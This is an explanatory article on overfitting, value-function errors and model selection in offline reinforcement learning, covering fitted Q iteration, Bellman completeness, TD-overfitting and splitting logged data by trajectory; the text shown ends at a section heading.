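# Overfitting and model selection in offline reinforcement learning with neural networks

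## Learning a policy from fixed data, and what model selection means

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning concerned with sequences of decisions. A program, the agent, acts in an environment and learns to maximize the total reward it receives. In the usual online setting, it learns by trial and error, collecting new experience with each version of its behavior. Offline reinforcement learning, called batch reinforcement learning in older work, trains only on a fixed dataset of past interactions. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives medical treatment as an example. Letting a half-trained program treat patients would be unacceptable, but hospitals have long records of what physicians did and what happened next.

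Learning from such logs usually involves a neural network. The quality of the result depends heavily on the network's size, the length of training and the strength of regularization, meaning any restraint that keeps the network from fitting every detail of its data. Making these choices is called model selection. It is fairly routine elsewhere in machine learning, but offline reinforcement learning rules out the obvious check of running the learned policy to see how well it does.

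### States, actions and values

At each step of an interaction, the environment is in a state s, such as a patient's vital signs or the image from a robot's camera. The agent takes an action a, and the environment returns a numerical reward r and a next state s′. The record (s, a, r, s′) is called a transition, and an offline dataset is a collection of transitions. The standard assumption is that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, possibly with some randomness. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The behavior policy is the policy, or mixture of policies, that produced the dataset.

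The return is the sum of rewards r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A policy's quality is its expected return from the states where episodes begin. Most of the methods below use the Q-function, which is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following a given policy.

Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) illustrates these quantities with an agent in a vertical corridor of three cells, numbered 1 to 3 from the top. The agent can move up or down. Leaving the corridor at either end stops the episode, and only the bottom exit gives a reward, of 1. With γ = 0.9, moving down is worth 1 from cell 3, 0.9 from cell 2 and 0.81 from cell 1. Moving up from cell 2 is worth about 0.73, because an agent that then turns round still reaches the bottom exit, but two steps later. If γ were 0, only the last move would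 have any value. If γ were 1, moving up and moving down from cell 2 would both be worth 1, so the values would not favour the shorter route.

The values in the corridor satisfy a consistency condition, the Bellman equation. For the best possible policy it reads

Q(s, a) = average over next states of [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) ],

where the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′. For a policy fixed in advance, the average over that policy's own actions replaces the maximum. The equation turns a question about a long future into one about a single step, and a log consists of single steps.

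Learning starts from Q-values that violate the Bellman equation. The temporal-difference (TD) error, r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a), measures the violation on one transition. Suppose the current estimates for moving down are 0.5 from cell 2 and 1 from cell 3. The logged move from cell 2 to cell 3 gave no reward, so with γ = 0.9 the TD error is 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0.5 = 0.4, and the estimate for moving down from cell 2 should rise.

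The Bellman error is the TD error averaged over all possible next states, so the two can differ when transitions are random. If the bottom exit fails one time in ten, ending the episode without a reward, then moving down from cell 3 is worth 0.9. An agent with this correct value still has a TD error of +0.1 nine times out of ten and −0.9 the tenth time. Its mean squared TD error is 0.09, while its Bellman error is zero. A log with continuous states usually contains only one next state for each state and action, so the TD error can be computed directly, but the Bellman error requires further estimation.

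### Why a table is not enough

The corridor needs a table of six numbers, and a table also works for somewhat larger problems. *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Tang and Wiens, 2021) used a simulator of sepsis patients with 1,440 discrete states and 8 treatment combinations, so a table would have 11,520 entries. A log of 300,000 transitions would average 26 visits to each entry.

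Real vital signs are continuous. Dividing ten of them into ten bands each already produces ten billion states, and a black-and-white image of 100 by 100 pixels has more than 10³⁰⁰⁰ possible values. Ernst, Geurts and Wehenkel (2005) point out in *Tree-Based Batch Mode Reinforcement Learning* that the learner must not only store values for the whole space but also determine them from a finite and generally very sparse sample. In a log of such data, nearly every state occurs only once, and the next patient's state does not occur at all.

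A function approximator replaces the table. It is a function with adjustable parameters, such as a neural network, that takes a description of any state and returns Q-values. Adjusting it to fit one patient's record also changes its output for similar patients, and this generalization is the reason for using it. Tang and Wiens, for instance, also described their simulated patients by 21 binary features, which a network can take as input. Using a function approximator requires decisions that a table does not. The hypothesis class is the set of functions the chosen model can represent, so a network with one hidden layer of 100 units has a smaller class than one with two layers of 1,000. A hyperparameter is any setting fixed before training, such as the width of the network, the learning rate or the number of training steps.

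### Fitted Q iteration

Ernst and colleagues set out the basic algorithm for combining logged transitions with a function approximator. It turns reinforcement learning into a series of ordinary regression problems:

1. Start with a Q-function Q₀ that is zero everywhere.
2. For every logged transition, compute a target y = r + γ max Q₍ₖ₋₁₎(s′, a′) from the previous Q-function.
3. Fit a new function Qₖ by regression, choosing the member of the hypothesis class whose outputs at the logged pairs (s, a) have the smallest average squared distance from the targets.
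4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a chosen number of iterations. The resulting policy takes, in each state, the action with the highest Q-value.

A log of one run down the corridor might contain three transitions, starting in cells 1, 2 and 3. In the first iteration, the targets are just the rewards, which are 0, 0 and 1. In the second they are 0, 0.9 and 1, and in the third they are 0.81, 0.9 and 1, which are the correct values. Each iteration extends the planning horizon by one step. If the next state is random, the targets are noisy, but least-squares regression estimates their average, which is the right-hand side of the Bellman equation.

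Ernst and colleagues used ensembles of regression trees in step 3, and Martin Riedmiller published a version with neural networks the same year. As Levine and colleagues describe, many deep learning variants take a limited number of gradient steps (small adjustments to the network's parameters) before recomputing the targets, rather than running each regression to completion.

The number of iterations must also be chosen. With exact values for every state, each iteration would shrink the largest error by a factor of γ. Ernst and colleagues show that the loss of return after N iterations is then at most 2γᴺB / (1 − γ)², where B is the largest possible reward. With γ = 0.9 and B = 1, the bound guarantees a loss of at most 0.1 after 73 iterations. But the bound applies to exact N-step solutions, and a fitted function adds regression error at every iteration. Stopping when the Q-function no longer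 changes is also unreliable with neural networks. Ernst and colleagues prove that the sequence of Q-functions converges for methods that predict by averaging training targets with fixed weights, such as nearest neighbors, but neural networks are not among these methods.

### How supervised learning chooses a model

Supervised learning, in which a model learns to predict known labels from examples, has a well-tested procedure for such choices. The practitioner divides the labeled examples into a training set and a validation set, trains each model on the training set, measures its loss (the average prediction error) on the validation set, and keeps the model with the lowest validation loss. A model that does badly even on its training set is underfitting, because its hypothesis class is too small or training was too short. A model with a low training loss and a high validation loss is overfitting,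 because it has learned peculiarities of its training examples that do not recur in other data.

The procedure works because every held-out example has a label to compare with any model's prediction, and because the held-out examples come from the same source as the cases the model will later be used on.

Fitted Q iteration is a series of regressions, so each one can be validated on held-out data. Ernst and colleagues note that the regressions are independent calls, so a user can adapt the model's complexity at every iteration. Tang and Wiens held out 10% of the data within each regression to decide when to stop it. This is sound practice, but it only validates the fit to that iteration's targets, which come from the previous Q-function and inherit its errors. A network can predict wrong targets accurately on held-out transitions at every iteration and still produce a bad policy.

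### Why the procedure does not carry over

The learned policy is ultimately judged by its return, but a log contains the outcomes only of actions that someone took. If a physician gave antibiotics and the patient recovered, the record doesn't show what vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) would have done. A classifier's label can be used to check any prediction, but a logged outcome can't be used to check a different action. Tang and Wiens therefore reject the observed returns in a validation set as a score for a new policy, which may act differently from the behavior policy in the same state. Levine and colleagues describe questions about other actions as counterfactual and consider them unavoidable, because a policy that improves on the data must at some point depart from them.

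Departures also change which states the agent visits. Levine and colleagues illustrate this with an easier problem than offline reinforcement learning, in which every logged state is labeled with the optimal action. If a policy trained by supervised learning errs on a fraction ε of held-out logged states, the best available upper bound on its expected number of mistakes over H steps grows with H²ε, because one mistake can lead to unfamiliar states where the error rate ε no longer applies. If the learner could collect labels in the states its own policy visits, the bound would grow only with Hε. For 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, H²ε is 10 and Hε is 0.1. A low validation error on logged states is therefore weak evidence about behavior in deployment, even with perfect labels.

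The loss in value learning is also not a reliable proxy for the return. Suppose the corridor is longer, so that every logged run takes 100 steps and ends with the single reward of 1, and γ is 0.99. A Q-function that is zero everywhere has a TD error of 0 on 99 transitions and 1 on the last, so its mean squared TD error is 0.01. It gives no guidance, because all actions tie. If the correct Q-function is instead shifted by 0.2, up in one cell and down in the next, with the same shift for both actions, its mean squared TD error is about 0.16. Its policy is still optimal, because the better action in each cell still has the higher value. Selecting by held-out loss would therefore keep the useless function. Tang and Wiens also found that TD error ranked policies poorly on their simulated patients.

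Kumar, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *A Workflow for Offline Model-Free Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, define overfitting and underfitting for conservative methods, which add a training penalty that lowers Q-values for actions the data do not support. A run overfits when its training objective is extremely low but the policy's actual return is poor, and it underfits when the objective is extremely high and the return is poor. Both definitions depend on the actual return, and they acknowledge that there is no direct proxy for it in logged data.

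### Coverage and out-of-distribution actions

How much can be learned about a policy from logged data depends on coverage, meaning how well the data include the states and actions the policy would reach. Theorists often express coverage as a ratio. *A Primal-Dual Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Linear MDPs* (2024) contains a standard version, which divides the share of time the target policy would spend at each state-action pair by that pair's share of the data. If a policy would give a certain drug in a certain condition on 5% of its steps, and that combination makes up 0.1% of the data, the ratio is 50. If the combination never appears in the data, the ratio is infinite.

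*Bridging Distributionally Robust Learning and Offline RL* (2023) reviews earlier theory and reports that most early guarantees required this ratio to stay bounded for every possible policy. *Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes this requirement as often unrealistic, since past data cannot be changed, and unnecessary for finding one good policy. If the algorithm is pessimistic where data are thin, the log need only cover what the target policy reaches. Ranking ten policies accurately requires more coverage, because the log must contain data on what each of them would do. A practitioner cannot simply compute the ratio, because the states that an untried policy would visit depend on the unknown environment.

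An out-of-distribution action is one that the data rarely or never contain in a given state. Fitted Q iteration uses the values of such actions even if it never trains on them, because the maximum in step 2 runs over all actions in the next state. In the three-transition log above, no transition moves up from cell 3. A table would keep its initial zero for that entry, but a neural network's estimate depends on its fit to other entries. The estimate may be far too high, and no logged outcome corrects it.

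### The selection procedure

These limits leave room for a procedure that resembles supervised validation in outline. A candidate policy is one of several policies trained under different settings, and the aim is to pick a good one:

1. Split the logged data into a training part and a validation part.
2. Train the candidates on the training part, each with its own hyperparameters.
3. Monitor each training run for signs of overfitting or underfitting that are visible without deploying the policy, as Kumar and colleagues propose.
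4. Rank the candidates. The framework of Tang and Wiens does this by off-policy evaluation, which estimates a policy's return from data that a different policy produced, here the validation part.
5. Test the few highest-ranked candidates in the real environment, if that is possible.

Tang and Wiens observed in 2021 that most reinforcement learning studies on health data skipped this process and fixed the hyperparameters in advance, which may not yield the best policy and makes comparisons between algorithms unfair. Step 5 depends most on the application. A robotics laboratory may be able to run three policies in an afternoon, but a hospital may be unable to run even one and would then have to choose by the ranking alone.

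## How neural value functions overfit

Like any supervised model, a Q-network can fit noise in its training data. Fitted Q iteration also uses the network's predictions to compute the labels for the next round, so its errors carry over. This causes overfitting through several mechanisms, and a larger network worsens some of them and reduces others.

### Approximation error and estimation error

Approximation error is the distance between the true function and the best function in the hypothesis class. Estimation error is the additional error from choosing a function using a finite sample, on which a poor function may happen to fit best. Enlarging the class lowers approximation error but usually raises estimation error, because a larger class has more functions that fit the noise by chance.

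Chen and Jiang (2019), in *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, worked out the estimation error of fitted Q iteration. Suppose the class contains |F| functions and satisfies a condition called completeness, explained below. To bring the loss of return below a fraction ε of the largest possible return, with probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm needs a number of transitions on the order of

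C · ln(|F| / δ) / (ε² (1 − γ)⁴),

where C is the worst coverage ratio over all policies. The size of the class enters only through a logarithm. A network with p parameters, each a 32-bit number, can represent at most 2³²ᵖ functions, so ln|F| is at most about 22p and the required data grow in proportion to the parameters. The planning horizon costs far more, since moving γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the bound by 10,000. This is a worst-case guarantee. Networks with many more parameters than training examples often generalize well in supervised learning, so the formula can't tell a practitioner which width to use.

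### Realizability and Bellman completeness

In ordinary regression, approximation error vanishes if the function class contains the true function. The corresponding condition for Q-learning is realizability, which means that the class contains the optimal Q-function, Q*. Fitted Q iteration needs more than this, because it regresses on the Bellman backup of its current function rather than on Q*. The backup is the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, computed from that function. A class is Bellman complete if it contains the backup of every function in it. *Free from Bellman Completeness* (2023) lists both conditions as crucial for Q-learning with neural networks, and notes that an algorithm can need exponentially many samples under realizability alone.

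The three-cell corridor from the previous section shows that adding one function to a class can break completeness. If the class contains only Q*, it is complete, because the backup of Q* is Q* itself, and fitted Q iteration returns Q* whatever the data. Suppose we add the function that is zero everywhere and start from it. Its backup is the immediate reward, which is 1 for moving down from cell 3 and 0 for everything else, and neither function in the class matches that. On the log of one run down the corridor, the targets are 0, 0 and 1. The zero function has a total squared error of 1 on these targets, while Q*, with values 0.81, 0.9 and 1, has an error of 0.81² + 0.9², or about 1.47. The regression therefore keeps the zero function, and the next round computes the same targets. The algorithm stays at zero forever, even though the class contains Q*, and more runs down the corridor would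 not change this.

The algorithm succeeds with one function and fails with two, but adding three more makes it succeed again. The three are the successive backups of the zero function, which account for rewards up to one, two and three steps ahead. The next backup is Q*, so the class of five is complete, and each regression on the log finds an exact match until the algorithm reaches the optimal policy.

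Chen and Jiang point out that adding functions to a class never harms realizability but may destroy completeness. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes the same point about adding just one function, and calls it a drawback of assuming completeness, since one would not expect a single extra function to make learning much harder. *When is Realizability Sufficient for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2022) explains that a larger class must also represent the backups of its new members, so enlarging it may worsen the violation of completeness. A class that contains every possible function is complete, but its estimation error is as large as it can be. A wider network can therefore be safer or riskier than a narrow one. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes completeness as rarely verifiable for a given class and problem. Where completeness fails, the algorithm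 has to replace each backup with the nearest function in the class, and the errors accumulate over the horizon.

### Early measurements of the trade-off

In *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Deep Q-learning Algorithms*, Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2019) looked for these effects in eight problems small enough to solve exactly, including gridworlds, a pendulum and a random graph, so they could compare every learned Q-function with Q*. They first gave the algorithm exact backups in all states, which removes sampling noise. Small networks still converged to functions much worse than the best one the same network could represent. They suggest that a network trained this way has to represent every Q-function along the path to the solution as well as the solution itself, which is the completeness problem in practice. The problem was much smaller with large networks. Outright divergence, in which the Q-values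 grow far too large, occurred in only 0.9% of the runs.

Overfitting appeared when they trained on sampled transitions. To compare sample sizes fairly, they recorded the sequence of Q-functions from one training run and repeated each of its regressions with different amounts of data. More data lowered the validation error, and a network with two layers of 256 units also earned higher returns with more samples. An intermediate number of gradient steps per sample worked best. Too few steps made learning slow, and too many produced fast early progress followed by a worse policy.

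They then tested how much a better stopping rule could help. Their oracle ran each regression to convergence, then returned to the intermediate Q-function with the lowest true Bellman error, or to the one whose policy had the highest true return. Both rules require knowledge of the environment that practitioners lack, and even then the gain was modest. Large networks performed better throughout, because the bias of small networks did more harm than the extra overfitting of large ones. The advantage of large networks may not hold for a fixed dataset, since the problems were small and the experiments on gradient steps and stopping collected new data during training.

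### Maximizing over noisy estimates

Regression errors are positive about as often as negative, and they largely cancel over many predictions. The maximum in the Bellman target upsets this balance because it favors actions whose values are overestimated. If a state has ten actions, each with a true value of 0, and each estimate has an independent standard normal error, the expected maximum of the estimates is about 1.54 rather than 0. It is about 0.56 with two actions and 2.51 with a hundred.

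Bootstrapping, which means computing targets from existing estimates, passes the excess on to earlier states. Suppose all rewards are 0, γ is 0.99, and every round of fitted Q iteration adds fresh errors of the same size. An average overestimate of b in one round becomes 0.99 × (b + 1.54) in the next. It reaches about 15 after ten rounds and 97 after a hundred, and levels off at 1.54 × 0.99 / 0.01, or about 152, although every true value is 0. With γ = 0.9 the limit is about 14.

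The overestimate is smaller than this in most real problems. It shrinks when a network's errors are correlated across actions and rounds, or when one action is clearly better than the rest. More data also reduce it. Averaging 25 observations for each action cuts the standard deviation of the errors from 1 to 0.2, and the limit from 152 to about 30. The policy depends only on the ranking of actions, so overestimates change it only when they differ across actions. Errors are largest where data are scarcest, so the maximum favors the actions that appear least in the log. A flexible network that closely fits the noise in its targets makes this worse, because more of the noise reaches the next maximum.

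### Actions that the data do not contain

A larger dataset reduces sampling noise, but it may not reduce errors on out-of-distribution actions, because more data from the same behavior policy adds few or no examples of those actions.

Suppose that physicians always gave drug A in a certain state. Drug A has a true value of 1 and drug B a true value of 0, but the network estimates drug B's value at 5. The next round of training takes the maximum over actions, so it uses 5 as the value of the state instead of 1. With γ = 0.9 and no rewards on the way, a state ten steps earlier gets a value of 1.74 instead of 0.35. The network may fit every target along this chain perfectly, on both training and held-out data, because drug B never appears in either. An online learner would prescribe drug B, observe the result and lower the estimate, but an offline learner can't try the drug.

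The problem can arise even in a bandit, which involves only a single decision. *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration* (2020) uses a bandit with a good arm and a bad arm. If the behavior policy mostly pulled the good arm, finding a good policy should be easy, but a learner that takes its estimates at face value can still fail. For example, if the log contains a thousand pulls of the good arm with an average reward of 0.6 and one lucky pull of the bad arm with a reward of 1, the learner will choose the bad arm.

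The usual remedies keep the maximum from falling on unsupported actions. A conservative regularizer lowers the values of those actions, while implicit Q-learning never evaluates them. Implicit Q-learning fits a value V(s) for each state using only the logged actions, with an asymmetric loss that penalizes V more for being below their Q-values than for being above them, which pushes V towards the value of the best logged action. Both remedies add a hyperparameter, either the strength of the regularizer or the asymmetry of the loss, and its best value can't be read directly from the log.

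### Moving targets

Unlike in supervised regression, the labels in deep Q-learning change during training, and researchers long suspected that this made training unstable. Most implementations slow the changes by computing the labels from a target network, a delayed copy of the Q-network.

Justin Fu and colleagues isolated the effect of moving targets in their 2019 experiments. They replaced each target with α times the new backup plus 1 − α times the current value, so a smaller α made the targets move more slowly. Slower targets also slow convergence. With γ = 0.99, an exact update multiplies the largest error by 0.99 per round when α = 1, but by 0.999 when α = 0.1. In most cases α = 1 gave the fastest convergence and the best final policy. Only the two smallest networks, with 4 and 16 units per layer, did slightly better with slower targets. Target movement alone did little harm in these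 experiments, but it mattered more when a weak network produced the targets.

### TD-overfitting

Fu, Rybkin and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL*, examined the targets of weak networks in much larger problems. (Preston Fu, the first author, is not Justin Fu.) They trained agents online on simulated robot tasks, such as making a humanoid crawl. Each agent stored its transitions in a replay buffer, and each gradient step used a random batch from that buffer. They varied the width of the Q-network from 256 to 4,096 units, the batch size from 4 to 4,096 transitions, and the number of gradient steps per new transition from 1 to 8. To measure generalization, they ran the current policy in a second copy of the environment with a different random seed and kept those transitions in a validation buffer that was never used for training.

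On the crawling task, wider networks had lower TD error on both the training and validation buffers, so network size by itself did not cause overfitting. Increasing the batch size did cause small networks to overfit. Larger batches give less noisy gradients, and they lowered the training TD error, but at widths of 256 and 512 the validation TD error levelled off or rose as the batch grew. In wider networks, this happened only at larger batch sizes. Preston Fu and colleagues named the effect TD-overfitting.

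Their explanation is that a small network has limited capacity, so it must use the same features for many states and actions. A gradient step that fits the targets of some transitions therefore also shifts the predictions for others, and those predictions then enter later targets. Noise in the gradient keeps the network from following poor targets closely when the batch is small, but not when it is large.

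They tested this explanation by training a passive network alongside the main Q-network. The passive network fitted the same targets but influenced neither the targets nor the agent's actions, so they could vary the two widths separately. A wide passive network did not cope with a small network's targets, as it should have if small networks failed only because they fit badly. When the main network had a width of 512, a passive network of width 2,048 had only a slightly lower validation error than a narrower one, and on the crawling task that error rose or fell slowly during training. When the main network had a width of 2,048, passive networks of width 512 or 1,024 matched its targets quite well, and the validation error fell. Passive networks narrower than the main one underfit somewhat, but poor targets did much more harm.

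The passive network's error measures how predictable the main network's targets are on new transitions, not how far they are from the true values. The evidence that small networks produce wrong targets is therefore indirect, but the experiment makes it hard to attribute the problem to the fit alone.

The best batch size increased with the width of the network and decreased with the number of gradient steps per transition. At eight steps per transition, it varied about fortyfold across widths. Small deviations from the best batch size had little effect. Training with batches 8 to 16 times too large took 30% more data to reach the same performance, and training with batches 8 to 16 times too small took 52% more. The target network's update speed mattered even less, consistent with the 2019 result. A tenfold change from its best value required 19% more data.

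These results come from online training with a replay buffer. An online agent tries the actions it overestimates and receives data that correct its estimates, and the validation buffer in these experiments kept receiving transitions from the current policy. With a fixed log, there are no new transitions for either purpose, and the number of gradient steps per transition keeps rising as training continues. The mechanism needs only bootstrapping and a network of limited capacity, both of which are present offline, but the measured thresholds may not apply there. The section on monitoring covers the use of validation TD error as a warning signal on a fixed log.

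### Loss of capacity in large networks

Making a network very wide does not guarantee good targets, because long training by bootstrapping can reduce the capacity that the network actually uses. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2020) documented this loss in *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* by examining a Q-network's last hidden layer, whose outputs are the network's features. The Q-value is a weighted sum of these features. The outputs of a 512-unit layer can vary in 512 independent ways across states and actions, but in far fewer if many units vary together.

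The effective rank of a feature matrix is the smallest number of its singular values that together make up at least 99% of their total. The singular values measure how much the features vary along independent directions. If a layer has four units and its feature matrix has singular values of 10, 5, 0.1 and 0.05, the first two sum to 15 out of 15.15, just over 99%, so the effective rank is 2.

In offline training on Atari video games, the effective rank fell after an initial period until only 20 to 100 of 512 directions remained active, and the policy generally got worse as it fell. Neither a dataset four times as large, with broader coverage, nor conservative Q-learning (CQL) prevented the collapse, so the distribution mismatch between policy and data could not be the whole cause. On a gridworld, the rank collapsed even when Kumar and colleagues started each regression from a freshly initialized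 network, and it also dropped when they evaluated a fixed policy by bootstrapping. It did not collapse when they trained the network on observed returns, without bootstrapping. They attribute the collapse to the tendency of gradient descent to find low-rank solutions, which often helps generalization in a single regression. In fitted Q iteration, however, each network fits targets from a predecessor that has already lost rank, so the loss of rank can compound.

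They also tried a penalty that keeps the largest and smallest singular values closer together. Adding it to DQN, the standard deep Q-learning algorithm, improved offline results on all 16 Atari games tested, with a median gain of 74.5%. Adding it to CQL improved results on 11 of the 16, with a median gain of 14.1%. In online training, the penalty lowered DQN's median performance by 11.5%. They conclude that it treats a symptom rather than the root cause.

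A year later much the same group proposed a cause and a different remedy. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *DR3*, studied the similarity between the features of a logged pair (s, a) and the features of the next pair (s′, a′), which they measured by the dot product φ(s, a) · φ(s′, a′). They trained Q-networks on 1% of the data from two Atari games in four ways:

- Supervised regression on observed returns kept the dot product low and stable.
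- Offline SARSA, which bootstraps from the action that the log records in the next state, did the same.
- TD-learning with next actions drawn from the behavior policy made the dot product rise steadily.
- Q-learning, which takes the maximum over next actions, also made it rise.

The contrast between SARSA and TD-learning shows that distribution shift cannot be the only cause of trouble in offline training. Both estimate the value of the behavior policy, and they differ only in that TD-learning may bootstrap from an action that is typical of that policy but missing from the log at that state. Such an action is out of sample but not out of distribution. The average Q-value stayed relatively stable while the dot products grew, so a practitioner who watched only the average would not have noticed the growth.

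The theory behind this concerns the noise in stochastic gradient descent, which trains on random batches. When a large network can fit its data in many ways, the noise steers training towards particular solutions. In supervised learning it favors solutions whose outputs are insensitive to small changes in the parameters, and these tend to generalize well. For TD learning, under a simplified model of the noise, Kumar and colleagues derived the quantity that training implicitly makes small:

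R = Σ [ ‖∇Q(s, a)‖² − γ ∇Q(s, a) · ∇Q(s′, a′) ],

where ∇Q is the gradient of a Q-value with respect to the parameters. The first term is the one from supervised learning. The second has a minus sign, so training makes the gradients of consecutive pairs more alike. For the last layer, the gradient is simply the feature vector, so this term is the dot product they had observed. When the next pair is itself in the log, the first term limits its gradient and keeps the second in check. When it is not, nothing does.

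A network with one weight shows why similar features can be harmful. Let Q = wφ, with a feature value of 1 for a logged pair and 1.2 for its successor, and let γ be 0.9. Raising w by 1 raises the prediction by 1 and the target by 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08. Each update towards the target therefore widens the gap, and a positive w grows without limit.

The remedy, DR3, adds the sum of the dot products φ(s, a) · φ(s′, a′), multiplied by a coefficient, to the training loss. On 17 Atari games with 5% of the data, it raised the normalized score, averaged over training, from 78.1 to 105.7 for CQL and from 25.9 to 60.2 for REM, a method that trains an ensemble of Q-functions. Performance still declined from its peak with further training, though less than without DR3, and the coefficient is one more hyperparameter to choose. A further experiment shows why the length of training is hard to choose. When DQN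 and CQL started from a high-performing Q-function and continued training on the fixed data, the policy got worse immediately, although the training loss stayed small.

### Whether the value function or the policy generalizes worse

The mechanisms so far all damage the Q-function. When actions are continuous, such as the forces at a robot's joints, a learner cannot list every action and take the best, so it trains a second network, the policy, to produce actions with high Q-values. This network can overfit too. In *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) separated the two sources of error by training the value function first and the policy afterwards, with different amounts of data for each, in 15,488 training runs across eight environments.

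The policy extraction method often mattered more than the value learning method. Advantage-weighted regression, a popular extraction method, imitates the logged actions, weighting each exponentially by its estimated advantage over the average action. An action with a weight of e¹⁰ counts about 3,000 times as much as one with a weight of e². A few transitions therefore dominate, and with 100,000 transitions and a strong weighting, the policy's training and validation losses diverged sharply. Directly maximizing the Q-value, with a penalty for straying from logged actions, did as well as or better than advantage-weighted regression in 15 of 16 settings.

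To test generalization, Park and colleagues measured how far the learned policy's actions were from a near-optimal expert's on three sets of states: the training states, held-out states from the same log, and the states the policy reached when deployed. They then continued training the policy online on six tasks. In many of them, errors on the training and held-out states stayed flat while errors on the policy's own states fell, and only the errors on the policy's own states tracked performance well. This agrees with the earlier bound for policies that drift into unfamiliar states. Noisier data with wider coverage generally gave better policies than cleaner expert data, which fits the same explanation.

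The value function can still limit performance, as it did in a maze task with sparse rewards and long trajectories. The group's next study focused on the horizon.

### Whether more data cure the problem

Too little data appears not to be the only cause of overfitting. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) generated datasets of up to one billion transitions, about a thousand times the usual size, for four hard simulated robot tasks. To remove other obstacles where they could, they gave the learner exact states rather than images, dropped goals that might lie outside the data, and checked that the same data-collection program gave enough coverage to solve versions with fewer objects. None of the four standard methods solved all four tasks, and all of them failed completely on the hardest, in which a robot arm had to move eight cubes. Enlarging the network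 35 times, to 591 million parameters, helped on some tasks but not enough, and changes to the learning rate, batch size, regularization and architecture brought no general improvement.

They traced much of the trouble to the length of the chain of bootstrapped targets. They tested this on a combination lock, a row of states in which one action moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the start. They compared ordinary one-step Q-learning with a 64-step version, which adds up 64 observed rewards before it uses the Q-function. In a lock of 512 states, the ordinary version passes values back through about 512 estimates and the 64-step version through 8. The two had similar TD errors, but the ordinary version's Q-values were much further from the true ones, and its errors grew with distance from the goal. Larger networks and lower learning rates made little difference. Q-values can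 therefore be very wrong even when the TD error at each step is small and the data cover every state and action.

On the robot tasks, multi-step targets substantially improved many results with networks of the same size. SHARSA, which also splits the policy into one part that picks subgoals and another that reaches them, was the only method to make real progress on all four tasks, though it did not master them all. Multi-step targets introduce another error because they depend on the logged actions in the intervening steps, good or bad. Park and colleagues acknowledge that such methods assume near-optimal behavior over short segments. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that in some problems no algorithm can shorten the horizon safely. The number of steps is therefore another setting whose best value depends on the quality of the logged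 data.

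## Splitting the data and choosing which settings to try

The first steps in the selection procedure are to split the logged data and train the candidates. The list of candidates must be short because each one requires at least one training run.

### Splitting by trajectory

A trajectory is the complete sequence of transitions from one episode, such as a patient's hospital stay or a robot's attempt at a task. Each trajectory should go entirely into the training set or entirely into the validation set. Supervised pipelines often shuffle individual rows instead, but doing that with transitions leaks information between the two sets.

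Consecutive states are often almost identical, and the next state of one transition is the starting state of the following one. If a random 20% of transitions go into the validation set, 96% of the held-out transitions still have at least one immediate neighbor in the training set. A large network can memorize the peculiarities of each trajectory and fill in the gaps, so its validation loss stays low even if it has overfit and would fail on a new trajectory.

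*The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* uses a hypothetical diagnosis problem to show how splitting by record can inflate accuracy. Two healthy people walk at 1 and 0.4 meters per second, and two people with Parkinson's disease walk at 0.6 and 0.2. A model tested on people it has never seen gets about half of them right. If each person contributes ten records and the split is by record, the model can recognize each person from the other nine and scores 100%. *Estimating blood pressure from the electrocardiogram* reports the same kind of inflation on real heart recordings, particularly when some people contribute many records. All of a patient's hospital stays should therefore go in the same set.

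Training on the early part of each trajectory and validating on the late part still leaks information between the two sets. *The frame-level leakage trap* (2026) compares three splits for a model that separates surface color from lighting in images. The model scored 17.65 decibels (higher is better) when frames were split at random, 17.28 when it trained on the earlier frames of each scene, and 16.16 on entirely new scenes. Characters and materials persist through a scene, much as a patient's age and underlying illness persist through a hospital stay.

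A log also contains less independent evidence than its number of transitions suggests. *Detecting Silent Action-Interface Mismatch with Calibrated Relational World Models* (2026) uses robot demonstrations with 160,414 transitions from only 1,243 episodes, and it counts episodes, not transitions, as independent trials. In two environments of *Offline Policy Evaluation via Mixed Bellman Residuals and Adaptive Critic Representations* (2026), each validation fold has 638 or 696 transitions from only 11 or 12 episodes.

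### What a held-out set costs

Holding out data for validation leaves less for training the policy, which matters most when data are scarce. *Importance of Empirical Sample Complexity Analysis for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found that the gap between training and validation error widened significantly as the training set shrank.

Some data must be held out for comparing candidates, because training them all on the whole log and comparing them on the same data can select a poor one. Nie, Flet-Berliac and colleagues (2022) compared 36 policies this way for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, in *Data-Efficient Pipeline for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Limited Data*. On a dataset that mixed expert and mediocre behavior, choosing the policy with the lowest TD error or the one with the highest Q-value gave a return of 328, while the best candidate reached 3,658. Comparing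 candidates on a single holdout set can also give misleading results.

Suppose that only 5 of 200 trajectories are good. A random 20% holdout contains 40 trajectories, and the probability that it contains none of the good ones is

(160/200) × (159/199) × (158/198) × (157/197) × (156/196) ≈ 0.32.

If a log has only five good trajectories, a random 20% holdout contains none of them about 33% of the time and exactly one another 41% of the time. If it contains none, the validation data hold no direct evidence that the good behavior leads to high return, and a candidate that learned it may score no better than one that did not. A 50% holdout misses all five only 3% of the time, but the candidates then train on half the log, and in another 3% of splits the training half has no good trajectories.

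Repeating the split reduces this risk without requiring more data. If a practitioner draws the 20% holdout five times, all five draws miss the good trajectories only about 0.4% of the time, but this takes five times as many training runs. The section on ranking uses Tang and Wiens's sepsis study to discuss how large a single validation set needs to be.

### Split, select, retrain
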